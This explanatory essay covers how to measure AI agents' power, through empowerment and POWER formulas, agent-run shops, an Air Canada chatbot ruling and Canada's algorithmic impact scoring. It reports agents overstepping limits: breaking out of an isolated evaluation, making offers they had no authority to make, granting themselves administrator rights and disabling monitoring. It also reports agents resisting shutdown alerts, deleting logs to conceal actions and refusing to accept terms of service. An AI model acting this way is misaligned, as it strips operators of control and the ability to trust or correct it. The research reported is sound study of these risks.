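*Empowerment* measures how much an agent's choice of action can determine what happens next. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) credits the idea to a 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues and defines empowerment as a channel capacity, which in communication theory is the most information a channel can carry. The agent's actions are the message sent, and the later state of the world is the message received. Empowerment is high if someone who sees only the outcome can tell which action the agent took.

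*Efficient Empowerment* (2015) gives the formula for a single step. For a world with separate states, and with the result in bits, it is:

C(x) = max Σₐ p(a|x) Σₓ′ p(x′|x,a) × log₂ [p(x′|x,a) ÷ p(x′|x)]

- C(x) is the agent's empowerment in state x.
- x is the current state of the world, and x′ is the next one.
- a is an action the agent can take.
- p(a|x) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state x.
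- p(x′|x,a) is the probability that x′ follows if the agent takes action a.
- p(x′|x) is the probability of x′ averaged over all the actions, with each action weighted by its probability.
- Σ means "add up", over the next states and then over the actions.
- "max" means that the calculation uses whatever probabilities p(a|x) give the highest total.

Suppose a hotel has to choose one of eight laundries for the coming year. In one deployment, an agent with read-only access can open 512 files about the laundries but cannot place an order. Whichever file it opens, the hotel still has not hired a laundry, so p(x′|x,a) and p(x′|x) are both 1. The logarithm of their ratio is 0, so the agent's empowerment is 0 bits.

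In another deployment, the same agent has to place the order, and each of its eight actions leads with certainty to a different laundry. The total is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each action. Then p(x′|x,a) is 1 for the laundry it picks, p(x′|x) is 1/8, and log₂(1 ÷ 1/8) = log₂ 8 = 3. Its empowerment is 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one laundry out of eight.

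The number of permissions an agent has is a poor guide to its empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions that all have the same effect, and therefore zero empowerment. If one of those actions starts to have a different effect, empowerment rises to one bit, because the agent now has two distinct choices. An auditor who only counted the functions in a software contract would miss this kind of change, because the count would be 100 in both cases.

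The result also depends on what counts as the later state. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as what the agent later senses. By that definition, the read-only agent has 9 bits of empowerment, because it can put any of 512 files on its screen. An auditor interested in the hotel has to leave out the screen and look only at the laundry contract. The period matters too. If the agent chose a laundry every month and the auditor counted the whole sequence of choices, the agent's empowerment would be 36 bits a year.

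The same calculation works for people. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures the empowerment of a person who works beside a robot, treating the robot's behaviour as part of the person's environment. Before the hotel adopted the agent, its purchasing manager could choose any of the eight laundries and so had 3 bits of empowerment. If the agent now signs the contract first and the manager cannot cancel it, the manager has 0 bits. Comparing the two figures would show that control has moved from the manager to the agent.

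### POWER, averaged over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They write their measure in capitals, as POWER, to distinguish it from the ordinary word:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the agent's current state.
- R is a goal, in the form of a number (the reward) for each state, and R(s) is the reward for the current state.
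- E is the average over many possible goals, drawn from a probability distribution that the researcher chooses.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.
- V(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards if it pursued R perfectly, with later rewards discounted by γ.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

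In the hotel example, suppose the agent's goal is equally likely to assign any reward between 0 and 1 to each outcome, and the outcome is permanent. The read-only agent can reach only one outcome, whose average reward is 1/2, so its POWER is 0.50. With two outcomes to choose from, the better one has an average reward of 2/3, as Turner and colleagues calculate. The agent that places the order can choose from eight outcomes, the best of which has an average reward of 8/9, so its POWER is 0.89.

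An agent with no control over anything still scores 0.50 because outcomes sometimes suit its goal anyway, which Barry called luck. The 0.39 difference between the two deployments comes from the agent's ability to choose, and is closer to what he called decisiveness.

Turner and colleagues used POWER to examine the claim that intelligent agents will tend to seek power. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping a range of options open is optimal for most goals. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries, because an agent that has been shut down has no options. This strengthens the argument that Bales examined, but the proof applies only to agents that pursue their goals perfectly. Turner and colleagues leave trained systems to later work and make no claim about when such systems might seek power on a large scale.

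### What a required approval takes away

Now suppose the hotel requires the purchasing manager to approve the agent's order. The agent can propose one laundry, and if the manager refuses, the hotel goes without. The effect depends entirely on how the manager behaves:

| Deployment | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Agent places the order alone | 3 bits | 0.89 |
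| Manager approves every order | 3 bits | 0.89 |
| Manager approves half of the orders at random | 1.5 bits | 0.69 |
| Manager approves only two of the laundries | 1.58 bits | 0.75 |
| Manager refuses every order | 0 bits | 0.50 |

If the manager approves orders at random with probability q, the agent's empowerment is 3q bits, because a refused order has the same outcome whichever laundry the agent picked. If the manager approves only two particular laundries, the agent has three possible outcomes (either of the two, or none), so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

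The hotel's written rule is the same in all four approval rows. A permissions list would show "human approval required" even if the manager had never refused an order. To calculate the agent's power, the hotel needs the manager's record of refusals, and preferably some test orders that a careful manager should refuse.

### What both measures leave out

Neither figure reflects how much an outcome matters unless someone adds that information. An agent that can choose between eight similar laundries has 3 bits, while one that can only decide whether to dismiss the entire kitchen staff has 1 bit. POWER can give serious outcomes more weight if the goals are chosen to do so, but the result then depends on that choice. Turner and colleagues point out that if the goals favour a dead end strongly enough, the dead end has the highest POWER.

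Human reactions are just as important. Suppose the read-only agent writes a short summary of the files, and the manager always hires the laundry the agent praises most. The agent can now bring about eight different outcomes, so its real empowerment is 3 bits, although its permissions have not changed. The formula can include the manager as part of the environment, but only if someone knows how the manager responds to each summary, which takes an experiment like the coin-flip trial with data analysts to find out.

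Nobody has a complete table of probabilities for an organisation. Even in robotics, where the environment is simpler, *Efficient Empowerment* describes the standard method as needing too much computation to use while a robot is running. Many companies now run agents in teams, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* notes that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several agents that affect one another.

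The formulas also don't account for the law. In them, an order is an event with a certain probability, whether it results in a binding contract, a void one or a criminal offence.

### Shops that agents run

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic tested what an agent does with control of a small business. A version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and messaged customers on Slack, while staff of Andon Labs, an AI safety company, refilled the fridge.

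The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. Claudius had the authority to set prices, but the customers had much of the influence over them. Nearly all of the customers were Anthropic employees, and they enjoyed seeing what they could get.

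Anthropic's December report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), describes much better results. Claudius now ran on newer models, could see what each item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. It rarely had a losing week, and the business expanded to New York and London. It still could not pay suppliers, a restriction meant to make it check with a person before buying anything.

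Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash, whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and the shop gave three times as many refunds as before. An approver who refused one request in nine at random would leave the hotel's agent with 2.67 of its 3 bits. Anthropic thinks Cash was a poor check partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same blind spots.

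Agents with the same permissions can get different results. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each had a Claude agent with a $100 budget to buy and sell their belongings. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking their owners for approval, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. In parallel runs that did not lead to real exchanges, Anthropic randomly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12. A weaker agent sold a broken bicycle for $38, and a stronger one sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

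The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage, and rated their deals just as fair as the others rated theirs. A list of permissions would not have revealed the disadvantage either, because every agent could post, bargain and close a deal.

Andon Labs has since given agents far more money. In April 2026 it opened a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude and has a company credit card. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGate who found no customers in the shop in September. Luna had started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left.

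Luna also manages staff. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported its first dismissal in August. According to Slashdot, the employee had come late, left their post and charged snacks to the shop's card. The SFGate reporter, however, thought people still had to rubber-stamp anything Luna decided. A clerk there sometimes ignores its instructions when he doesn't want to leave the shop floor, and told a journalist, "It's almost like I'm running the store." Luna may have had more power over whether staff kept their jobs than over their daily work.

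In the latest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invented and ran 15 online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments, and that no human was allowed to help. The businesses launched on 30 November 2026. After 77 hours they had made 12 sales in total, and all 15 had lost money, about $2,700 altogether. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 a business, but made no sales.

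These agents had almost complete power over how to spend their $1,000 but hardly any over whether strangers bought what they offered. Permissions show only the first kind of power. The test was also very short, and few human founders make a profit in their first three days. Its results are weak evidence of what the same agents could do in a year, or with an established company's customers.

### Whose rights and duties changed

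When an AI agent makes a deal, a person or company has to carry it out. Andon Labs' founders signed the three-year lease on Luna's shop, so the rent is due even if Luna closes the shop. In Project Deal, the agents' bargains took effect because Anthropic had promised to carry them out and its employees brought their goods. One agent, with its owner's permission, bought 19 ping-pong balls as a gift for itself. The agent cannot legally own them, so they presumably belong to the employee whose budget paid for them or to Anthropic.

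Claudius twice nearly made a commitment it had no right to make. It offered an employee $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to act as a security officer, and someone then pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. It and Seymour Cash were also ready to fix a price for onions that a customer would buy in January, until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Nothing in the agents' tools prevented either offer, and both were stopped only because an informed person read the messages.

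A Canadian case began after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within a week, and got no refund.

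In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

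Moffatt had to establish five things:

- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care.
- The statement was untrue or misleading.
- Air Canada had been negligent in making it.
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it.
- Moffatt had lost money as a result.

The tribunal accepted all five. It saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, which with interest and fees came to $812.02.

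Air Canada therefore acquired a duty to pay and Moffatt a right to the money. The chatbot acquired no rights or duties, and it did not exercise legal power in Hohfeld's sense either. The tribunal found that the airline had carelessly given a customer false information, and a mistake on an ordinary web page would have had the same consequence. The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had changed the terms of the ticket, as an employee with the right to grant a refund might have.

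As far as the decision shows, the chatbot could only answer questions, yet its answer led a customer to buy two tickets and cost the airline $812.02. A measure of the chatbot's power that counted only its permission to use the refund system would give a score of zero and miss this effect.

The ruling leaves open harder cases in which software concludes contracts, because this chatbot only gave information. The tribunal needed only ordinary rules on negligence to decide against Air Canada, so Anthropic is too sweeping in its report on Project Deal when it writes that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", if it means that no law applies. Negligence rules help less if two agents agree on a price that neither owner would have accepted and nobody was careless.

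### Granted and effective permissions

An agent's *granted* permissions are what its operator has allowed it to do. Its *effective* permissions are what it can do, given its access, its skills and any flaws it finds in other people's software. Empowerment and POWER depend on effective permissions, because both are calculated from what would follow if the agent took an action, whether or not anyone had approved it.

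Agents can exceed their permissions even in routine use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude went beyond what it should have done on other organisations' systems, with minimal impact. In a far more serious case in July 2026, supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

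As with the chatbot, the claim is against the company. To prevent such cases, an operator can have a capable agent, or a person with similar skills, try to get past the limits in a copy of the system.

An agent's effective power can also be smaller than the list suggests. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service while running its businesses. Although it had a debit card and a browser, it could not buy from any supplier that required customers to accept terms.

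### A tendency to seek power

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested how often agents that can exceed their permissions try to do so. Seven models administered a Linux computer in an isolated test environment, with ordinary tasks such as configuring a login service or creating a user account. Each run consisted of ten tasks in a row, and the model could see the names of upcoming tasks.

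Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task needs. They looked for five indicators:

- *Self-preservation*, such as adding its own key to the main account so that it can get back in later.
- *Increased autonomy*, such as giving itself full administrator rights while it creates an account for someone else.
- *Resource acquisition*, such as diverting computing time from other programs.
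- *Environment modification*, such as turning off security monitoring and calling this an optimisation.
- *Strategic concealment*, such as deleting the record of its commands.

Each model worked under four conditions. Its instructions contained a warning that the operators would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, a notice that people would review its work for shortcuts, both messages, or neither. With ten runs per condition, there were 2,800 tasks in total.

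Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models, also served as the judge. It read all the logs and flagged 51 tasks as power-seeking. Human reviewers rejected 11 of these, which left 40, or 1.4%. The corrected rates were:

| Model | Tasks with power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
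| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

The threat of termination did not raise the overall rate. Before correction, the rate was 1% with the threat alone and 2% with neither message. To check that the method could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power in 40 further runs, and the judge flagged all 40.

The top score may be too high. Gemini 2.5 Pro often finished a task, saw the name of the next one and started on it before it received the instructions. Azarm and colleagues think this was partly confusion rather than strategy. The distinction matters less to an operator than to someone studying the agent's motives, because a confused agent with administrator rights can change as many files as a strategic one.

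The low scores are less reassuring because they exclude refusals to stop. In some runs, the model received a security alert, with the correct code, telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts as attempts to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues recorded this separately as resistance to goal modification, although their definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight and resisting termination. The alerts were genuine, though an administrator who suspects a forged message is right to be careful. If the refusals counted as power-seeking, the level for at least these two models would not be "minimal".

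Other choices also affect the figures. The judge was told to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice. The human reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks it had cleared and assumed it was right about the rest. Power-seeking occurred in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer, and agents now do much longer tasks. None of the seven models is among the strongest now available.

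Even a perfect version of this benchmark would measure a tendency rather than power. All seven models had the same access to the same kind of isolated computer, so differences in their scores reflect what they did with it. A model that gave itself full administrator rights gained control of a test environment that the researchers could delete. Luna, by contrast, has a credit card and staff whether or not it tries to get more.

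This definition of power-seeking also excludes some actions that increase POWER. If the hotel's agent needs a payment account to do its job and asks for one, it gains options, and Turner and colleagues would count the request as power-seeking compared with making do without one. Azarm and colleagues would not, because the task requires the account. An agent could therefore score zero on their benchmark and still accumulate a great deal of power if its operators kept giving it tasks that required more access.

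An operator needs to know both how often an agent goes beyond its task and what the agent can access. If the average rate of 1.4% carried over to real work, an agent that handled 1,000 tasks a month would go beyond its task about 14 times. At the hotel, most of those attempts would fail if the agent could only read laundry files and the limits on its access held. If the agent had access to a payment account, a single attempt could empty the account.

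## Comparing institutions with Canada's impact score and a proposed power index

A hotel with one purchasing agent can review the agent's orders and count how many the manager refuses. A government cannot study hundreds of systems so closely and needs a quicker way to compare them. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) reports more than 400 systems in 42 federal institutions, from early research to tools in daily use. Federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire for new systems that make or support decisions about people. A second, proposed instrument would compare organisations rather than systems, describing how much power technology companies, governments, universities and the public have over one another because of AI.

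### How Canada scores a system

The questionnaire is called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. A department completes it once at the start of the design phase and again before it puts the system into use. The current version, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The answers about risk add up to the *raw impact score*, which can reach 169 points:

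| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups served, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who built and configured it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether anyone can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision, such as benefits or immigration | 1 | 8 |
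| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, sources, bias | 16 | 55 |

The other 41 questions produce the *mitigation score*, which has a maximum of 77. Consultation can earn 10 of these points, and measures for data quality, procedural fairness and privacy can earn 67. The two scores combine as follows:

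- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% or more of its maximum, the current score is 0.85 × the raw impact score.

Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 points to get the reduction. The current score, as a percentage of 169, then determines one of four levels. The next table combines the current ranges with the main duties in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. (The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration.)

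| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As for Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation online | Individual explanation of any refusal | As for Level II | As for Level II |
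| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human | A human |
| Special approval | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

The government amended the directive in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring among the aims. A consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), had proposed notice at all four levels. It also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use these records to correct problems.

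### One model in two departments

Suppose two departments buy the same AI model, which reads documents and assigns each one to a category. The Department of Harbours uses it to sort mail by team, and if the model makes a mistake, a clerk forwards the letter the next day. The Department of Family Benefits uses it to sort claims into "ready to pay" and "needs investigation". An officer makes the final decision on every claim, but a claim marked for investigation waits eight weeks, and the officer can see the mark.

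Harbours may not need to complete the assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes software that forwards emails according to fixed keywords but includes software that sorts applications by complexity using criteria the machine has defined. Sorting general letters with a trained model falls between the two. The guide recommends that departments consider following the rules voluntarily where they do not apply, and Harbours does so.

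The points below are illustrative, but they stay within the maximum for each area.

| Area | Harbours (mail) | Family Benefits (claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 4 | 13 |
| System | 6 | 6 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 5 |
| Impact | 7 | 34 |
| Data | 14 | 31 |
| Raw impact score | 41 | 98 |
| Share of 169 | 24.3% | 58.0% |
| Level | I | III |

Both departments bought the same model from the same vendor and configured it the same way, so the model itself accounts for none of the 57-point difference. Family Benefits gets more points for the project because it serves poor families and its decisions often end up in court. It gets 27 more for impact, since a wrongly delayed claim can leave a family without rent money for two months, and 17 more for data, since claims contain medical and financial details.

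The different levels lead to very different duties. Under the 2023 rules, Harbours could let the model sort letters without notice, expert review or human involvement. Family Benefits would need an expert to review the system, its deputy head to approve it, and a human to make each final decision. The assessment's emphasis agrees with a definition of power based on deployment, since questions about the system and the algorithm can contribute only 32 of the 169 points, or 19%.

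The mitigation rule can lower a system's impact level. Suppose Family Benefits has 61 mitigation points, 79.2% of the maximum, so its score stays at 98. It then earns one more point by publishing its procedure for dealing with outdated data. Its current score falls to 0.85 × 98 = 83.3, or 49.3%, which is Level II. The department could now let the software refuse claims on its own, although a wrong refusal would harm a family as much as before.

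Not knowing an answer can have the same effect. The government tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer, though a few questions offer "unsure" or "unknown". Suppose 14 of Family Benefits' 98 points come from questions that a less careful team could not have answered, such as how long the harm from a late payment lasts. That team's system would score 84, or 49.7%, and would also be in Level II. It would be safer to report a range, here 84 to 98, and apply the duties for the highest score.

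### A higher score does not mean more influence

At Harbours, the model's category determines where nearly every letter goes, so the degree of its power over the mail is close to 1. At Family Benefits, suppose officers refuse 30% of claims marked for investigation and would refuse 20% of the same claims if the model had marked them ready to pay. The degree of the model's power over those claims is then only 0.10, yet the claims tool's impact score is more than twice the mail tool's. This is sensible if the purpose is to protect people, because losing a benefit is much worse than waiting an extra day for a reply about mooring fees. But it means that the government cannot use the scores to find where software most influences decisions.

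The answers would not show the 0.10 either. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out the questions, which cover whether automation is full or partial, whether the department logs overrides, and whether it trains staff about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Departments do not have to enter the number of overrides or compare decisions made with and without the system. If the officers at Family Benefits started to follow every mark without reading the claim, the department could give the same answers and get the same score.

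The assessment covers some of the other dimensions that Dahl and later writers described. The kind of decision corresponds to scope, and whether clients can challenge a decision is part of how hard it is to refuse. For domain, however, the department reports only the *share* of its clients to whom it applies the system. A tool that screens all 300 holders of a rare fishing licence therefore falls into the top band, while one that screens a million pensioners, a quarter of the four million total, falls into the bottom band.

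A single score also does not show whether a system can help people, harm them or both. *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs*, from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), describes software that the department uses to find applicants eligible for permits. The software leaves the other applications to an officer, who may still approve them. An officer also checks whether each applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. The software can therefore help applicants by finding them eligible, but it has much less power, if any, to get them turned down. A system that could only turn people down might get the same score, although the department could explain the difference in a text box.

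The maximum points for each area act as weights, and data counts for slightly more than impact. In principle, a system could score all 52 points for impact and all 8 for the kind of decision and still be in Level II, as long as it scored no more than 24 points combined in the other four areas, for a total of at most 84, or 49.7%. Such a system might use a few simple facts to make irreversible decisions about people's rights, and under the 2023 rules it could do so without a human. Even full marks for impact, decision and data together come to 115 points, or 68%, which is not enough for Level IV.

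The government could fix this without changing any weights by placing a system in at least Level III, whatever its total score, if a department rated its effect on people's rights or health as "very high". A low score for data would then no longer cancel out a severe effect on people.

### Coverage, compliance and self-scoring

Robodebt shows why it matters which systems a department has to score. The Canadian directive covers about 97 institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces. It excludes systems from before April 2020 unless a department has significantly changed them. It also excludes software that only automates calculations or applies clear legal rules. The directive would probably have covered Robodebt's averaging, because the averaging replaced an officer's judgement about what someone had earned and no law prescribed it. But a department that regarded averaging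 as simple arithmetic could have decided that the system needed no assessment.

Departments were slow to publish assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited an early newspaper report that only one had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later counted 18 published assessments. Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that departments are supposed to put them on the government's open-data portal, and that some are there.

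Dividing 18 by the 400 systems in the register would not give a compliance rate, because the two counts come from different dates and the register includes research projects and other systems that do not need an assessment. The government compiled the register from existing assessments, but also from access-to-information requests and answers to questions in parliament. This suggests that it had no complete list of its systems beforehand, and without one nobody could tell how many assessments were missing.

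Each department scores its own system, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires a review at Levels II, III and IV, which provides a check on the department's scoring. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* summarises one case, in which data scientists from the foreign ministry examined the immigration department's assessment of its own model. Reviewers can also come from universities, unions, advocacy groups or private companies (Government of Canada, 2025).

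However, Level I systems need no review. A team that underestimates its system's impact may place it in Level I and so avoid the review that would have exposed the mistake. Reviewing a random sample of Level I assessments would make this less likely and would take little extra work.

A department can also try out different answers. In an old version of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the Government of Canada invited teams to use the questionnaire as often as they needed while they designed and introduced a system. Repeated use can show a team which changes would reduce the risk, but also which answers would reduce its duties. Research Money reports that critics worried from the start that a questionnaire may be a weak way to evaluate a system and that the impact score leaves room for interpretation.

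Outsiders may find it hard to check the answers. IRCC (2023) gave one of its tools 52 points and placed it in Level II, with 35 points for mitigation. According to the published assessment, the department may keep the tool's rules secret to protect the immigration system. This may be justified, because applicants could tailor their applications to published rules, but readers who know only the score cannot judge whether it is right.

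Even honest scores are not always comparable. One set of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives 30 points and Level I to a model that helps employment insurance staff decide which cases to handle first. Another of the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a similar model for reducing a backlog 27 points but the higher Level II. The department probably used versions of the questionnaire with different maximum scores.

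An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum raw score of 126. A score of 40 was 31.7% of that maximum, which is Level II, but it is 23.7% of the current maximum, which is Level I. The same system would probably not score 40 on both versions, because the questions have changed too. A ranking of all published scores would therefore partly reflect when each department completed the form. Percentages are better than raw scores, but older systems would need to be reassessed with the current questions to be properly comparable.

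The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the officials in charge of the tool call it a work in progress. Revising it has probably made it better at identifying risks, but it has also made risks harder to track over time. Scoring a fixed sample of systems under each version would show how much each revision changed the scores.

### An index of actors

The Canadian assessment includes questions about who built a system, but the answers do not show how far a department depends on its vendor. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues proposed the AI Power Disparity Index in 2025 to describe relationships of this kind. They start with four groups: the technology sector, governments, academia, and civil society, which includes the general public. For each pair, A and B, they would describe A's power over B by its bases, means, scope and degree, along with the costs to A and to B.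 They would account for domain through the number of actors over whom A has power.

Kim and colleagues chose to measure actors rather than algorithms because they want to know who is gaining control over AI and who is losing it. A study of one biased hiring tool may reveal an injustice, but it can miss a gradual shift of money, data and expertise towards a few companies. Actors can also be asked to justify what they do, and Kim and colleagues think holding anyone to account requires a record of who has power.

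Their definition of influence supports the same conclusion. It comes from a later book by Dahl and Bruce Stinebrickner and requires that one human actor's wants, preferences or intentions affect what another does or is inclined to do. Software without wants cannot have influence in this sense. The effect must also be consistent with what the influential actor wants, which excludes some important cases. For example, hospitals used the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. If the hospitals wanted care to go to the sickest patients, the outcome was contrary to their wants, and the index would not count it as an exercise of the hospitals' power.

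Kim and colleagues think it is futile to look for a single number for a company's power over everybody. Power is a relationship, and a company that can decide what a university department studies may have no influence on a court. The dimensions are also hard to convert into one another, because nobody knows how much data would give a company as much power as a low cost of persuasion. They plan to produce a power profile of each actor, a set of figures for each pair of actors, and a report that explains them.

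But they say that their approach is compatible with combining the dimensions, and they call their proposal a composite indicator. They admire the Human Development Index and the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration, because each reduces a complicated subject to one easily understood number.

### How experts would complete it

The proposal leaves most decisions to experts. They would decide which groups to include, which indicators to use for each dimension, where to get the data and how to handle gaps in it. They would also advise on who should publish the index and how often.

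Kim and colleagues recommend a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and answer again, until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity matters because the experts come from groups with power over one another. A representative of a small charity might hesitate to contradict a famous professor or a large technology company in a meeting. To find the experts, the organisers would begin with their own contacts, ask them to suggest others, and recruit from groups that were still missing.

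Nobody appears to have published scores from the index by early December 2026. The 2025 paper develops a theory of what the index should measure, which is the first of ten steps in a handbook on composite indicators by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The other steps include selecting data, filling gaps, putting different quantities on a common scale, choosing weights and testing how far the results depend on those choices.

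### One pair, filled in

Suppose an invented company, Tamarack, sold the model to Family Benefits and still maintains it. Its entry in the index might look like this, with the department's power over Tamarack beside it:

| Dimension | Tamarack's power over the department | The department's power over Tamarack |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Only its engineers can retrain the model | Pays 40% of the company's revenue |
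| Means | Recommends settings, sets prices and update dates | Can end or renew the contract |
| Scope | How many claims officers investigate | Which features Tamarack builds |
| Degree | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cost of using the power | A day of a consultant's time | Six months of negotiations |
| Cost to the other side of refusing | 14 months and $6 million to replace the model | Possible loss of 40% of revenue |

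The department adopts 90% of the settings that Tamarack recommends and would have chosen 20% of them without its advice, so the degree is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Tamarack builds 80% of the features that the department requests and would have built 50% of the requested features anyway, which gives 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Neither figure would be in the contract, so to estimate them a researcher would need records of what each side had planned before it learned what the other wanted.

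The two degrees don't establish that Tamarack has the upper hand, because one is about settings and the other about features, and the department could end the contract tomorrow. Kim and colleagues limit their index to "episodic" power, meaning power that somebody exercises. If experts apply this strictly, they will commit the exercise fallacy by giving the department's right to end the contract no weight until the department uses it, even if the possibility keeps Tamarack's prices down. However, Kim and colleagues define degree as the extent to which A *can* change B's behaviour, which is a capacity. The experts would have to decide whether to measure the exercise of power or the capacity for it.

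They would also have to decide what the cost to B means. Kim and colleagues describe it in one place as the cost of refusing A and in another as the cost of complying, but these have opposite effects on A's power. Tamarack is powerful partly because refusing its terms would cost the department $6 million. If complying cost $6 million instead, the department would have a strong reason to refuse, and Tamarack would have less power.

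### What an index takes for granted

An index's designers must define power before collecting any data, and readers of the final table may never notice that decision. Kim and colleagues measure power over others and leave out "power to", so a charity that used AI to serve twice as many people might not rise in their index. An index based on Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' five kinds of power would include control over how people interpret facts, and might rank the same actors differently. Expert consultation only partly solves this problem. The first round is meant to confirm that the general approach is valid, although the organisers would revise it if the experts objected.

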